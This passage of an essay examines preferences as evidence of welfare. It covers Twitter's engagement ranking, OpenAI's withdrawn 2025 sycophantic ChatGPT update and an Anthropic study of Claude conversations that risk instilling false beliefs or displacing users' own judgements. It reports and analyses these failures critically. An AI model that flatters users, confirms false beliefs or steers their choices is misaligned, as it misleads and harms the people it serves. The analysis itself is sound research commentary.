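Social media companies have usually relied on behaviour rather than ratings. In April 2023, Twitter chose tweets for each user by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. The company's tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with this system than when they saw the newest tweets first. If we infer what people want from what they do, we would conclude that they wanted the tweets the system chose.

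*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 people in the United States, recruited in February 2023, who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's system would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the person followed, then shuffled the two sets together. They asked participants directly how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

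The table shows how the tweets that Twitter's system chose differed from the newest ones. The figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers were spread. A difference of 0.06 is very small, and 0.47 is fairly large.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |
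| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own anxiety | +0.12 |
| Reader's own sadness | +0.09 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |

Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets the system chose, but they liked its political choices less than the newest political tweets. So time spent on the site is poor evidence that people want what they see there, at least for political tweets.

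A hedonist can't easily use these results to decide which tweets were better for people. The system's choices made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. We can't just add up the last four rows, because nobody has shown that a standard deviation of anger is as bad as a standard deviation of happiness is good.

Participants' answers may also have been misleading, since someone might enjoy a furious argument about politics and be ashamed to say so. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a 2020 national survey, and people may read more carelessly when they aren't answering questions about every tweet. These are reasons to be cautious about the size of the differences, but they don't make time on the site a better measure of what people want.

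Milli and colleagues then selected the ten tweets that each participant said they most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty. These were less angry and less hostile than the ones Twitter's system chose, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection. A website that gave people what they said they wanted might therefore show them fewer insults to their own side but about as many to their opponents.

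This seems to be partly due to how the researchers picked the tweets. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied, and the researchers first broke ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell greatly and readers did not see more from their own side. This exploratory work used only about twenty tweets per person, so we don't know how well the method would work on a whole website. But it suggests that we can sometimes avoid feeding people's hostility without overriding any of their stated wants.

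### When people like the wrong answer

Ratings caused a more obvious failure at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company released a ChatGPT update that made the system flatter people, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

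Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its standard tests also looked good, though none of the tests specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers said the system's behaviour felt slightly off. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

We shouldn't blame the ratings for everything, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. A thumbs-down also usually means that something has gone wrong. But the users who tried the new version were rating how it felt to talk to, and had little chance to find out what would happen if they acted on its advice. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of its first statement, OpenAI admits that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

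Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They studied conversations that might lead people to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, an assistant might confirm a man's belief that his neighbours are spying on him, tell a woman that her boyfriend is "toxic", or write messages that she sends to him word for word.

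The researchers used AI systems to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was a serious risk of false beliefs, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Milder cases were much more common in some areas. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems.

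To see whether people liked these conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three problems, conversations with at least a moderate risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, but those who seemed to have acted against their values or made a judgement that wasn't their own gave fewer. Some had sent a message the assistant wrote and then complained that it didn't sound like them.

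These ratings don't show that people forgive false beliefs more easily than bad advice. The researchers often identified a harmful action or judgement by the user's regret, so low ratings from those users are unsurprising. Someone with a false belief usually doesn't know it is false. If an assistant persuades a man that his neighbours are spying on him, he may be very grateful for the warning and give the same thumbs-up as a man whose neighbours really are spying on him.

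The ratings for risky conversations are harder to interpret. Only some users give ratings, and they rate whole conversations, so a woman might have liked the assistant's help with her tax return and hardly noticed what it said about her boyfriend. We also don't know how she would have rated a more careful answer. The AI classifier was within one level of human judges more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels, from none to severe. Still, these conversations had higher ratings than average, and they would probably have had lower ones if people strongly disliked being steered.

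Training an assistant on people's choices doesn't have to make it worse in this way. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a person's judgement, and generated 32 answers to each. Picking the answers that the reward model scored highly made little difference to how often the assistant took over. So the reward model didn't favour such answers the way users seemed to, but it didn't meaningfully reduce them either.

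Users may also be choosing knowingly when they let an assistant decide. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. A man who hates choosing restaurants loses nothing important by letting an assistant choose, and he would find repeated questions about what he really values in a meal tiresome.

### Modelling values instead of preferences

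Tan and colleagues think the trouble begins with treating preferences as basic. A preference shows that someone ranks one thing above another, but not why. We can't tell from a woman's preference for the flattering answer what she would want when the letter is to her employer, but we can make a fairly good guess if we know that she cares about her brother and doesn't want to be cruel.

They suggest modelling a choice in three stages. A person first judges the options by each of the things she cares about, such as kindness and honesty. She then tries to weigh these judgements against one another, and finally she decides what to do. At the second stage she may be unable to say which option is better. In their example, someone has to choose between a democracy where he would be at severe risk of poverty and a country where he would be comfortable but have no political freedom.

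We shouldn't record his two options as equal. If they were exactly equal, an extra $100 in one country would make it the better choice, but he would probably still be undecided. A reward model can't represent the difference between being undecided and seeing the options as equal. If people in his position split evenly between the two countries, it gives both the same score, as it would for two identical brands of salt.

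Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Edelman and others, which argued that AI systems need richer and more structured models of what people value than rankings or loose verbal descriptions can provide. For the second man at the bridge, such a model might record that he values both the villagers' lives and seeing his children grow up, and that he thinks the villagers' lives matter more tonight. That would be far more useful to the commander than knowing only that he prefers to go.

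But a richer model needs more evidence. If a man's behaviour doesn't show whether he wants the villagers alive or dead, it won't show how he weighs courage against fatherhood either. Tan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not be enough, and suggest that language models could supply some of what is missing, because they have learned from a great deal of human writing how people use words like "cruel" and "helpful". This would let a machine estimate reasonably well what most people mean by cruelty, though not necessarily what a particular woman would regret saying to her brother.

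They also propose that we stop trying to make AI systems maximize anyone's preferences. An assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, much as a doctor should meet those of a good doctor, and the people affected should agree on what those standards are. A good assistant would admit when it wasn't sure what a user wanted. It would help the user think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and it would refuse to harm other people on the user's behalf. On this view, the assistant should tell the woman that her third paragraph is cruel, even if she will give it a thumbs-down.

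This is an attractive way to design an assistant, partly because the assistant can often behave well without knowing exactly how well anyone's life is going. For the same reason, the approach is less useful for a welfare calculation. A hospital with excellent standards for treating patients may still need to know whether a new drug does more good than an old one. Someone also has to set the assistant's standards. Ideally the people affected would do this together, but if they disagree, or if nobody asks them, the company that builds the assistant will probably decide.

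### Why preferences are still worth having

If we stop relying on people's preferences, we have to rely on somebody else's opinion of what is good for them. History gives us many reasons to be wary of that, since officials, priests and husbands have often been sure that they knew better than the people in their care. A designer whose assistant talks to millions of people could do more damage than any of them. Sharma and colleagues similarly think that AI systems can weaken people's control over their own lives by replacing their judgements, even with well-meant ones.

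People also know a great deal about themselves that nobody else does. The woman knows what her brother said to her last Christmas, and the assistant doesn't. If an analyst gets her welfare wrong, her objection can help correct the mistake only if the analyst treats it as evidence.

The studies of Twitter and Claude are less damaging than they might seem to the case for using preferences as evidence of welfare. Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see, and their answers showed that engagement was misleading. Sharma and colleagues found some of the harm from AI-written messages because users said they regretted sending them. In both cases, the evidence against one preference was another preference. So we could conclude that some preferences are better evidence than others, and keep using the better ones.

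That defence works for the woman who regrets her letter, but not for the man who will always believe that his neighbours are spying on him, because he may never express a preference that reveals the mistake. To find out that he is worse off, somebody has to check what his neighbours are doing. Most of us would consider that fairly mild paternalism, since he presumably wants to know whether they are spying.

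Choosing which preferences to trust is also slightly paternalistic. If a designer ignores what people click on and goes by what they say on reflection, some of them may wish she had gone by their clicks. But this is easier to justify than replacing their wants with her own, because she is still choosing among things they want and can tell them what she has done.

Tan and colleagues could accept much of this. They object to making preferences an AI system's target, but they are happy to use them as data it can learn from. Hausman and McPherson take much the same view of preferences in welfare economics.

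### Checking an estimate

Anyone estimating people's welfare from what they do and say can catch many mistakes by asking a few extra questions. The first is for whose sake people want something. The commander can use the interviewer's question about the flood. A survey about an AI assistant could ask whether an answer was good for the user, good for other people, or just pleasant to read, instead of combining all three in one thumbs-up.

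She should also compare several kinds of evidence. For the letter, she could look at which answer the woman chose, what she said about it, and whether she and her brother are still speaking. If the measures agree, she can be more confident, though they may all share a fault. If they disagree, she shouldn't simply take an average. OpenAI's early users and expert testers disagreed because they were noticing different things, and averaging their views would have produced an assistant that still flattered people, only less.

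Asking again later is often the best way to find out whether someone benefited. A woman who writes her brother an angry letter may love a flattering answer about it on Monday and regret that answer on Thursday, after he has read the letter. But she may also forget why she was angry, or come to think the quarrel was for the best because that is easier to live with. It helps to ask more than once and to decide in advance how long to wait, so that nobody can stop as soon as the answers are convenient.

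The commander can't do this with men who have died. At best, she can ask men who volunteered for earlier missions that were cancelled at the last minute. Suppose that ten years later, nine out of ten are very glad to be alive. That is good evidence that the years were worth having, and so that dying would have been a great loss to them. It is weaker evidence about whether they would have been right to go, because a man can be glad he survived and still think he should have been willing to die.

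Finally, she should report a range instead of a single figure. Suppose that after talking to the second man, she thinks that between 5 and 15 of the 45 assigned to his wish is for his own sake. His welfare then changes by between 5 − 40 = −35 and 15 − 40 = −25. With 30 for the villagers, the total changes by between −5 and +5. She can be fairly sure that he would be making a sacrifice, but she can't say whether the mission would do more good than harm. If she reported only the middle total of 0, she would hide how much more reliable the first conclusion is than any conclusion about the second.

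She shouldn't include in this range the chance that his comrades have threatened him. If she thinks that chance is 10 per cent, she could lower her estimate slightly and send him anyway, but it would be much better to find out whether they have.
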